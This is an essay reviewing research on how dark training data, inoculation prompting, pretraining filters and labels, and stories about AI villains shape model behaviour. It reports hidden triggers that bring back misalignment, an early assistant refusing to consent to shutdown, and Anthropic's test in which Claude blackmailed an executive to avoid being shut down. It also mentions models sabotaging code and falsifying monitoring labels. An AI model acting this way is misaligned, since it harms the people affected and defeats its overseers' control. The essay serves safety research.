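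The difference matters for a model that already has a bad trait. Grant and colleagues continued training an evil model on evil data. Compared with unprotected training, steering lowered its evil score by 61.0 points and inoculation by 0.7. Their inoculation chose at random from three instructions. A single fixed instruction did somewhat better in similar tests, but still much worse than steering.

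### Misbehaviour that returns on cue

After inoculation, a model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training prompts, as GPT-4.1 did after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction about being malicious and evil. The model behaved well without a system prompt, but it gave misaligned answers under system prompts as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code. The highest reported rate of misaligned answers for these models is 31%.

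Another of their experiments is more relevant to fiction because it used a role-play instruction. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten copies with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked in the same format without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time.

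When the researchers restored the instruction, the models identified as Hitler almost every time. Some did so in up to 90% of answers when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the persona. Far fewer prompts triggered it when the training instruction instead asked for answers that a well-known twentieth-century person might have given. The models were also less dangerous than the name Hitler suggests. On the standard misalignment questions, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the training instruction, compared with 11% for models without inoculation.

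An artificial marker for unsafe examples can still trigger misalignment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned an invented token before fine-tuning so that it could mark unsafe examples. After fine-tuning on risky advice, every tested system prompt containing the token raised misalignment. Negating the instruction or replacing the token with an English synonym often brought out the misbehaviour too.

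These results may apply less to reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. It has begun using the method to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues point out that models in reinforcement learning train on replies they wrote themselves, often with written reasoning, and they tested the effect of both features. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When they restored the exact instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training replies itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers in the model trained on its own replies. In DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training replies cut the rate under the exact instruction from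 18.4% to 3.1%.

This suggests having the assistant write its own horror scenes for training, along with reasoning in which it notes that the user wants fiction. But developers who train on human-written horror usually do so because the assistant's own prose isn't good enough. Dubiński and colleagues also found that conditional misalignment increased as the training replies became less probable for the model, so distinctive human prose may carry more of this risk. Unlike a requested scene, though, the replies in their study were lies.

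### Adding ordinary conversations

Developers can also dilute risky examples with ordinary ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. In ordinary tests, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. This table gives the rates of misaligned answers when a system prompt asked the model to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the insecure examples.

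| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly reduced GPT-4o's misalignment when the cue was present. Even models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code showed some misalignment. If these results carry over to fiction, adding several cheerful conversations for each bad horror example would make the assistant look safe in ordinary tests without making it much safer for novelists.

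Training on ordinary conversations afterwards seems to work better. After 10,000 helpful examples, GPT-4o still misbehaved in only 0.1% of answers in ordinary tests and 0.41% with the coding prompt. Most of the remaining misbehaviour came from two of the eight questions. The researchers did not design these experiments to compare mixing with later training, and they used different amounts of data, so the gap is only weak evidence that later training works better.

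The kind of corrective data may matter as much as the amount. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. So corrective training after horror data should probably include conversations in which the assistant writes something grim for a novelist and then treats them well.

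### Stratified inoculation

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the lost skills and the hidden triggers. Ordinary inoculation attaches the same instruction to every example, so the model never sees the wanted trait without a request for the unwanted one. In stratified inoculation, the developer finds a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted trait, and gives them varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. Some are neutral, some are irrelevant and some explicitly forbid it. All other examples keep the inoculation instruction.

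In the main experiments, 5% of the distinct examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training run. The table gives average scores out of 100 under a standard "helpful assistant" prompt. Both methods used the same clean examples.

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Wanted, ordinary inoculation | Wanted, stratified | Unwanted, ordinary inoculation | Unwanted, stratified |
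|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / flattering agreement | 93.6 | 95.4 | 47.1 | 22.9 |
| French / capitals | 52.9 | 71.2 | 11.5 | 4.7 |
| Stating its confidence / poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 16.4 | 11.4 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 58.3 | 22.5 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 76.7 | 17.4 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 73.3 | 22.9 |

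The unwanted trait fell in every case, and the wanted trait rose in all but one. Emergent misalignment also fell for each kind of harmful advice, for example from 29.3% to 10.6% after training on the medical data. The triggers became weaker but did not disappear. A direct request for the unwanted trait could still bring it out. Under a range of prompts that didn't ask for harmful financial advice, the stratified model scored 28.6 for it, compared with 3.9 for a model trained only on clean examples.

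A developer could instead discard the flawed examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried training on only the small clean set, repeated to fill the run. This produced fewer unwanted answers under varied prompts than stratified inoculation, but it taught less of the wanted trait, and almost half of the answers in the financial case were unusable. For horror, discarding flawed scenes is probably best if enough good ones remain.

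When examples were sorted wrongly, putting flawed ones in the clean set made the unwanted trait much more common, while inoculating clean ones did little harm. If the assistant's remark after a horror scene could be either a joke or contempt for the user, the developer should leave the scene out of the clean set. A horror corpus would be much harder to sort than the datasets in these experiments, because each had only one wanted and one unwanted trait, and the researchers built the clean versions themselves.

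### Four ways to frame a horror scene

A developer might have a well-written scene in which the caretaker of a remote cottage listens to his guests go to bed and decides which of them to kill first. The developer could use it as the assistant's reply in any of these ways.

| Framing | What comes before the scene | Nearest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Bare reply | A user asks what to check before renting a cottage. | Insecure code that nobody requested |
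| Explicit inoculation | The same question, with a system prompt that calls the assistant malicious and evil. | Insecure code with the same system prompt |
| User's request | A user asks for a scene about a murderous caretaker. | Insecure code requested for a class |
| Named collaborator | A system prompt says that the assistant helps a novelist, who then asks for the scene. | The role-play system prompt in the Hitler experiment |

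Researchers have tested only the experiments in the last column, so everything that follows about the scene itself is inference.

The bare reply is the riskiest, for the same reason as the monologue sent to the heir. Adding the instruction to be malicious would make the reply less surprising and should keep most of the menace out of ordinary conversations. But it could leave triggers like those in the insecure-code models, and the data would still contain a bad example that the developer could have avoided by writing a better prompt.

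When a prompt requests a dark scene, writing the scene is an appropriate reply, so there is no ill intent to explain. Inoculation adds an instruction to be malicious, which leaves the reply bad but attributes it to the prompt. Adding that instruction to a requested scene might even teach the model to associate horror with malice. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculating clean data did not significantly harm performance on the task, but on the Reddit data it made the model worse at following instructions. Inoculation is therefore more useful for flawed examples that a developer can't rewrite or discard, such as requested scenes that end with an insult to the user.

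Dark examples can still cause misalignment when the user's request gives a legitimate reason for them. After training on the code requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompts mentioned a class, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Horror should be safer, because a murder in a story hurts nobody. Varying the requests might also help keep the model from tying its behaviour to one phrase, though GPT-4.1 learned to respond to mentions of a class even from varied teaching requests.

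A system prompt that describes the assistant as a novelist's collaborator makes the purpose clear throughout a long conversation, including when the novelist asks for a crueller second draft. A vague prompt may add little, since neutral instructions gave almost no protection in Grant and colleagues' tests. A developer could check whether the prompt makes the scenes more predictable by measuring the loss with and without it.

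The collaborator prompt also differs from an inoculation instruction because it stays in place after training. A writing product would probably use a very similar prompt in every conversation, so novelists using the product would see any bad behaviour the model learned under that prompt. Before release, the developer should test the assistant under the product's system prompt with questions unrelated to fiction, such as what to check before renting a cottage.

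## Filtering and labelling dark text in pretraining

Pretraining documents usually have no user request attached, so a developer can't justify a murder scene by pointing to a novelist who asked for it. The developer can remove the scene from the corpus, keep it as it is, or keep it with a context tag, a label that gives the model information about the text. The best choice may differ between a newspaper's report of a murder trial, Browning's *Ordinary Men*, and a horror novel about a caretaker who kills his guests, even though all three describe killing without recommending it.

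### What filters remove

The simplest filters are lists of forbidden words. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes every page containing a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms, which was first compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) examined 100,000 of the excluded pages and found that only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual pages. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

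Long documents suffer most. By Dodge and colleagues' counts, the list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the average excluded page was more than three times as long as the average surviving one. If a fraction *q* of all words is on the list, and the listed words are scattered at random, a document of *n* words survives with probability

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* were 1 in 50,000, an invented figure, a 500-word trial report would survive filtering 99% of the time, but a 100,000-word novel or history would survive only 14%. Splitting the books into 5,000-word chapters before filtering would save about 90% of the chapters.

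A word list also can't distinguish between different uses of a word. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples of sentences from a news corpus that contain frequently blocklisted words. "Terrorist" appears in a sentence about a man who reportedly called a woman one when they first met, and "raped" appears in a wish that this happen to people awaiting trial. A sober report of a rape trial would also contain "raped".

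Trained classifiers make mistakes too. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested two word lists and two classifiers on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. One classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. Other flagged text included a piece of music history about a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s and a critic's praise for a drag queen character.

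The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not a general error rate. The two students also disagreed with each other 15% of the time. But some groups clearly fared worse than others. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual word list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Neither this audit nor the one of C4 measured how often filters remove novels or book-length histories.

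Quality filters may be more likely than safety filters to remove horror. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of web text. The sexual word list removed 2.3% of sentences that mentioned Western men and 4.2% of those that mentioned Western women. A quality filter that favours text resembling pages popular on Reddit removed 44.6% of the sentences about men and 33.1% of those about women. Such a filter could therefore remove the caretaker novel because it doesn't read like a popular web page, regardless of its plot. Outsiders can seldom check because developers now tend not to release their filters, according to the paper's survey of 55 technical reports.

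### What removal does to the model

Removing the trial report, the history and the novel deprives the model of their facts and craft, but it can still learn about murderers from the rest of the web.

Removal also doesn't reliably make a model safer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They fine-tuned each model as an assistant, including some safety training, and then trained it further on school maths, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken an assistant's refusals. After the maths training, the model pretrained only on text scored 0 complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model pretrained on unfiltered text. They suggest that a model pretrained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

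A follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, is consistent with this. Of four models tested straight after pretraining, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding (the usual way of choosing each next token). But the other three were also trained on refusals and rewritten versions of unsafe text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing unsafe text.

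The evidence on whether filtering reduces a model's knowledge is mixed. Sam and colleagues' safe-only model answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model given the extra material from the start. In the earlier study, removing unsafe text lowered the trivia score only from 35.2% to 34.6%. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of removing Browning's work, because trivia questions rarely test whether a model understands why ordinary men agree to shoot civilians.

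Filtering seems to work better against dangerous technical knowledge. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered out knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, which made their models harder to retrain for harmful purposes. A developer could likewise filter out working recipes for poison and keep a novel in which a woman poisons her husband.

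### Keeping dark text unmarked

A model trained on unmarked text has to infer from the words alone what kind of document it is reading. Castillo and colleagues express this with a simple formula. If *f* is a possible source, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, and *x* is the text so far, the probability of the next token *t* is

P(*t* | *x*) = Σ_*f* P(*t* | *x*, *f*) × P(*f* | *x*)

In effect, the model averages its predictions for each possible source, weighted by how probable that source seems, so a few lines typical of Reddit can make it write more like Reddit. Similarly, training on the caretaker novel makes a model more likely to continue horror as horror, which is what a novelist wants. But a real guest's message about a caretaker who listens at bedroom doors might also look like the start of a horror story. Fine-tuning the model as an assistant should make this confusion less likely.

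The best argument for keeping unpleasant text unmarked comes from a later step in Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment, which used C4 as the clean text. The researchers found that the posts made their one-billion-parameter models more toxic. They then tried to reduce the toxicity in two ways, by giving the models a written instruction to be respectful and by steering them away from toxicity as they generated text. This table gives the toxicity of the models' output, from 0 to 100, on two standard sets of prompts.

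| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Written instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before any treatment but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the pretraining data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, the 10% model had a Toxigen toxicity score of 27.45, compared with 38.86 for the clean model. The gap was much smaller after fine-tuning on ordinary good answers, with scores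 of 37.62 and 39.27.

Strong steering produced the most impressive figures, but it also raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. This means the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 1 in 14 to 1 in 25. The clean model's loss rose only from 2.60 to 2.88. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison because it left the two models with almost the same loss (2.65 and 2.63), and the 4chan model was still less toxic on both tests.

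Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If *v*_i is the direction for feature *i*, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

*E*_i = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*_i · *v*_j|

Entanglement is 0 when a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny artificial model with twelve features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them sharply reduced their entanglement. Toxicity may be one of these rare features in C4. If so, pushing a model away from toxicity would also disturb unrelated concepts, and adding 4chan data would make the push more precise.

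The evidence from the larger models fits this explanation but is less direct. Probes for toxicity were more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan, but only by about one percentage point on average. However, more of the model's components reached high accuracy, and steering acts on the most accurate ones. Comparing this model with one trained on extra harmless forum posts would help establish that the toxicity, not the informal language, made the difference.

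Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share of toxic data by experiment, and they leave role-play data to future work, so their 10% should not be read as a recommendation for horror. Their result also depends on toxicity being rare in C4, whose makers had already removed pages with obscene words. The evil persona vector appears very early in pretraining, so cruelty is probably not as rare, and adding novels might do little to sharpen the model's concept of it.

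A toxicity score would also miss the caretaker, who may never use rude language. Steering a writing assistant away from cruelty might ruin the villains it writes, so the developer would need a way to turn the steering off for fiction.

### Tags for harm

A developer can label unwanted text during pretraining instead of correcting the model afterwards. The idea goes back to Korbak and colleagues' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), which, as Castillo and colleagues describe it, marked segments of text with a "good" or "bad" token. The models learned from both kinds of text, and supplying the "good" token during use reduced undesirable output without hurting performance on other tasks. The models were small, with around 100 million parameters.

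Later labels have had uneven effects. Li and colleagues tested a method that labels each text as toxic or non-toxic in a sentence placed before it. Prompting the model with the non-toxic label cut its Toxigen score from 41.40 to 18.99, but its Real Toxicity Prompts score only from 31.15 to 30.09.

Maini and colleagues inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in every passage their scoring had identified as unsafe, with the number of tags equal to 5% of the passage's length. A 1,000-token murder scene would receive about 50 tags, and a safe passage would receive none. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag can serve as a warning that the text is unsafe. If a passage seems 60% likely to be unsafe, the model should give the tag a probability of roughly 0.6 × 5%, or 3%, at the next position.

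Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses this warning while the model writes:

1. Keep several partial answers and extend each with a number of possible next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, calculate the probability that the harm tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the answers that the model considers most likely, and repeat.

Maini and colleagues combined the tag with other changes to the data. Their safe-only model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests. Adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe text reduced this to 33.6%. Then adding conversations in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst text reduced it to 25.1%, and adding essays on the ethics of such requests reduced it further to 20.0%. With the tag and Safe Beam Search, the rate fell to about 8%. It was about 30% when the researchers introduced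 the tag only in fine-tuning, so the association seems to survive later training better when the model learns it in pretraining. Tagging 5% of positions worked better than tagging 3% or 10%.

The best time to introduce safety tags during pretraining depends on the decoding method the model will use. Sam and colleagues introduced the tags and other safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Safe Beam Search generally worked best when the tags were present from the start, and those models also separated safe from unsafe text most clearly in their activations. With ordinary decoding, models were often safer when the data was introduced at 20% or 60%. Models that started earlier saw more safety data, but more of it did not consistently make them safer, so the timing itself probably matters.

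Safe Beam Search is poorly suited to fiction because it discards half of the candidates at every step, even when all of them are harmless. If the model has learned to associate murder scenes with the tag, the method would steer the caretaker's story away from murder even when a novelist has asked for it. Neither study tested creative writing, and both mainly measured compliance with harmful requests.

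Rewriting has its own drawbacks. In one example, Maini and colleagues' method turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child. The opening of the conversation explains that lynching was wrong and connects it to racism, but leaves out the city and the year. It also describes the victims hanging from trees, which the original page doesn't mention. The rewriting instructions require every sentence to be safe even out of context, and one template is for a YouTube Kids script. A careful textbook version of Browning might still be useful, but a horror novel rewritten under these rules would no longer be horror.

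### Labels for source

A label can also identify where a text comes from without judging it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"). They put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text, and trained the model to predict the document but not the domain. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

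A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test performance of an ordinary model trained on 50% more data. The final training stage without addresses was necessary, because a model that always saw addresses during training scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions when tested without them, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model.

The address also gives the developer some control over the output. Gao and colleagues had their models write 4,096 short texts, with and without the Wikipedia address in front, and scored them with a classifier trained on toxic comments. The address reduced toxicity in both models, but more in the MeCo model than in the ordinary one, and they describe the overall reduction as several-fold. Part of the reduction may come from a change of subject, since a model imitating an encyclopaedia is less likely to produce insults. The result doesn't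 show that the same model would treat users better in a conversation.

An unsuitable web address can lower a model's accuracy. The MeCo model answered 53.6% of common-sense questions correctly with 4chan's address in front of the questions, compared with 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 54.7% with none. Gao and colleagues found that scrambled addresses and topics assigned by a model gave similar benefits to real addresses, and concluded that labels help mainly by grouping similar documents together. This makes labels such as "horror fiction" or "court reporting" look practical, though they didn't test such labels on dark content.

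One label for a whole novel is crude, because violent and harmless chapters would get the same label. Castillo and colleagues instead label each segment of a document separately, using 844 features of its content that they derived from another model's activations. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives these labels through a separate channel, which its processing of the text can use but not alter. This could allow a developer to request menacing text through the labels, without relying on a prompt to set the tone. However, they estimate that labelling a corpus the model reads only once would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

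### Telling depiction from endorsement

Maini and colleagues' scoring rules largely measure what a text contains. A text can score 0 only if it contains no violence or references to illegal activities. Depictions of moderate violence and brief mentions of crimes score 3. Stance matters more at the top of the scale, where encouraging violence scores 4 and violent threats score 5. But a text receives the highest score that applies to it, so a historian who describes a massacre can't lower the score by condemning it.

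The scoring models add their own errors. One candidate model gave a page about robotic sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation, apparently because of a joke about the sun as a ball of fire. Another gave Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity. Maini and colleagues chose a better model, but they combined it with a second classifier and used the higher of the two scores, which catches more unsafe text but also produces more false alarms.

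The table below applies the different kinds of label to the three documents and to an invented forum post that praises the murderer. The harm tags are based on an interpretation of the scoring rules and assume that the developer tags everything that scores 3 or more.

| Text | Harm tag | Source label | Genre label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial report | Yes | A newspaper | Court reporting |
| *Ordinary Men* | Yes | A publisher | History |
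| Caretaker novel | Yes | A bookseller | Horror fiction |
| Post praising the murderer | Yes | A forum | Opinion |

The historian and the murderer's admirer get the same harm tag. A model trained with this tag might learn to be wary of the whole subject, which would make it a poor history tutor. The source label separates all four texts in this example, but it would not always do so, because forums also host horror stories and booksellers also sell propaganda.

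A genre label fits the developer's purpose better. It lets the model learn that the caretaker's voice belongs in horror fiction and not in an answer to a guest's question about a real cottage. But it doesn't record what the author approves of. *The Turner Diaries* (1978), a novel that promotes racist violence, would get the same label as other thrillers. A developer could add a second label for whether a text encourages harm to real people. This would separate *The Turner Diaries* from the caretaker's story, and the forum post from the trial report. Judging whether a text encourages harm is harder than spotting violence, particularly when the narrator is a murderer who thinks he is reasonable.

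Any label could also become a trigger, as the instructions in inoculation prompting sometimes do. A model that has learned cruelty under the label "horror fiction" might treat users worse whenever the prompt contains that label or even mentions horror. To find out, researchers could pretrain copies of a small model on the same corpus, with the horror novels unmarked in one copy, tagged as harmful in another and labelled by genre in a third. After identical fine-tuning, they would compare the copies' horror writing and test how honestly each treats users, with and without the label in the prompt.

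## Stories about AI villains

Suppose the caretaker who listens to the guests go to bed were the software that runs the cottage's locks and heating. The story is as dark as before, but its murderer is now an AI, like the assistant that a developer is training. A model learns in training that the Assistant is an AI, so when it predicts what the Assistant would do with control of some locks, it may draw on training text about other AIs. Much of that text is about machines that turn on people, such as HAL 9000, which murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, which starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

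Researchers call this worry self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind wrote about it as TurnTrout in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real. Two studies from 2026 provide better evidence, although neither separates the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI.

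### Which texts the Assistant draws on

The first hint came from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. When a user asked it to consent to being shut down, it replied that it enjoyed living and learning and did not consent. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for the training passages that had done most to make this reply likely. For a prompt *x*, a reply *y* and a training passage *z*, they estimated

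influence of *z* = d log P(*y* | *x*) / dε, at ε = 0

where ε is a little extra weight given to the passage in training. A high value means that the extra weight would make the reply more likely.

In a model with 52 billion parameters, the passage that most influenced a reply about being shut down was a scene where HAL's crew is about to leave and HAL asks why. The second most influential passage was about a man dying of thirst in a desert and did not involve AI. In a much smaller model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had nothing to do with being shut down. For two other replies, in which the assistant talked like a power-hungry AI, the top passages in the large model were almost all articles about the dangers of AI.

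So an AI character influenced the Assistant, but so did a frightened human and a good deal of non-fiction. However, Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training text, and they analysed pretrained models, not the fine-tuned assistant that gave the replies. Their estimates also describe small changes to a finished model, which may differ from what happens over a whole training run.

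*Story Imprinting* found in preliminary tests that stories about AIs did not transfer their characters' traits to the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans did. The characters' behavior mattered more than whether they were AIs. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 4,000 stories about helpful people and 4,000 about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, characters in one group started talking about bees and those in the other about crows, and the researchers swapped the animals in a second dataset. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%.

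If this also holds for villains, HAL, like Hannibal Lecter, may be a bad influence because he is calm, expert and polite. Skynet would matter less because it hardly talks to anyone. But the researchers fine-tuned a finished assistant on short synthetic stories, and a model might rely more on whether a character is a human or a machine during pretraining, before anyone has taught it how the Assistant behaves.

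### Four models with different reading about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied that earlier stage by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the main corpus. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs facing dilemmas, which made up about 1% of their training data. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

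The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The researchers had generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503. They also gave all four models the same post-training, with fine-tuning on conversations followed by preference training. This table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training come from tests with a prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

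| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | Before, held-back questions | After post-training | After, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Extra misaligned AIs | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Extra aligned AIs | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Removing text about AI made the model choose better, and some of the benefit survived post-training. This is evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of novels. The filter removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000, but also any that mentioned OpenAI or large language models. It removed documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". It also discarded a news report about military ethics that described a robot for finding land mines.

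Part of the gap may also come from the format of the test. The researchers showed each question with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. If a model picks the first option out of habit in a share *b* of cases, and otherwise chooses the misaligned action at a rate *m*, its measured rate is

*r* = *b*/2 + (1 − *b*) × *m*

The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency of this kind. If it chose the first option 60% of the time, the top of the range for most of the prompts, *b* would be 0.2 and a true rate of 31% would appear as about 35%. That is well below 44.7%, so the tendency probably explains only some of the difference. Each model also comes from a single training run, because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

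The model trained on misaligned documents made slightly more misaligned choices before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to correct later, which is also how Li and colleagues explained their results with 4chan posts. But text about badly behaved AIs can make a finished assistant worse, at least when the model reads it late. When the researchers added such documents only in a final round of a billion tokens, misaligned choices rose to 73.5% before post-training and were still at 42.6% afterwards.

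None of this protected the models from harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned all four on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and every model developed emergent misalignment. No version of the pretraining text did consistently better than the others. After the financial training, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. That model did keep its good scores through a long period of harmless fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions.

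### Why Claude blackmailed an executive

The best-known case of an AI acting like a film villain comes from an Anthropic safety test. In the test, a model with access to a fictional company's email reads that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives the same figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The scenario was contrived, and Anthropic has said that it has not seen such blackmail in real use.

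In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributed the blackmail largely to the pretrained model, rather than to post-training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour. When Anthropic ran a shortened version of its post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off. If post-training had been the cause, the rate should have risen. At the time, nearly all of Claude's alignment training consisted of ordinary chat, without any of the tools the model had in the test.

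Anthropic publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They think Claude treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI would act in one. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

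They then tried to change those expectations with better stories. They had a pretrained model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them, followed by ordinary chat data, significantly reduced misbehaviour on tests that tempt a model to act unethically. A larger set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

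The researchers also tried a more direct method, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and why the act would be wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this reduced misbehaviour at least as much as about 85 million tokens of the temptation examples.

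Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but that does not mean the underlying problem is gone. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI.

### Whether science fiction was the cause

The success of positive stories doesn't prove that stories about AI villains caused the blackmail. The positive stories might have worked by giving the model a better idea of how to behave in situations its safety training hadn't covered.

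A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article offered another explanation, that fictional and real AIs both resist shutdown because an AI can't pursue its goal once somebody has switched it off. The reasoning in one of the published blackmail runs fits this well. The model wrote that its main goal was to serve American interests, that being shut down would end its ability to do so, and that Kyle's affair gave it leverage. A model could reach these conclusions without having learned them from stories about AI villains.

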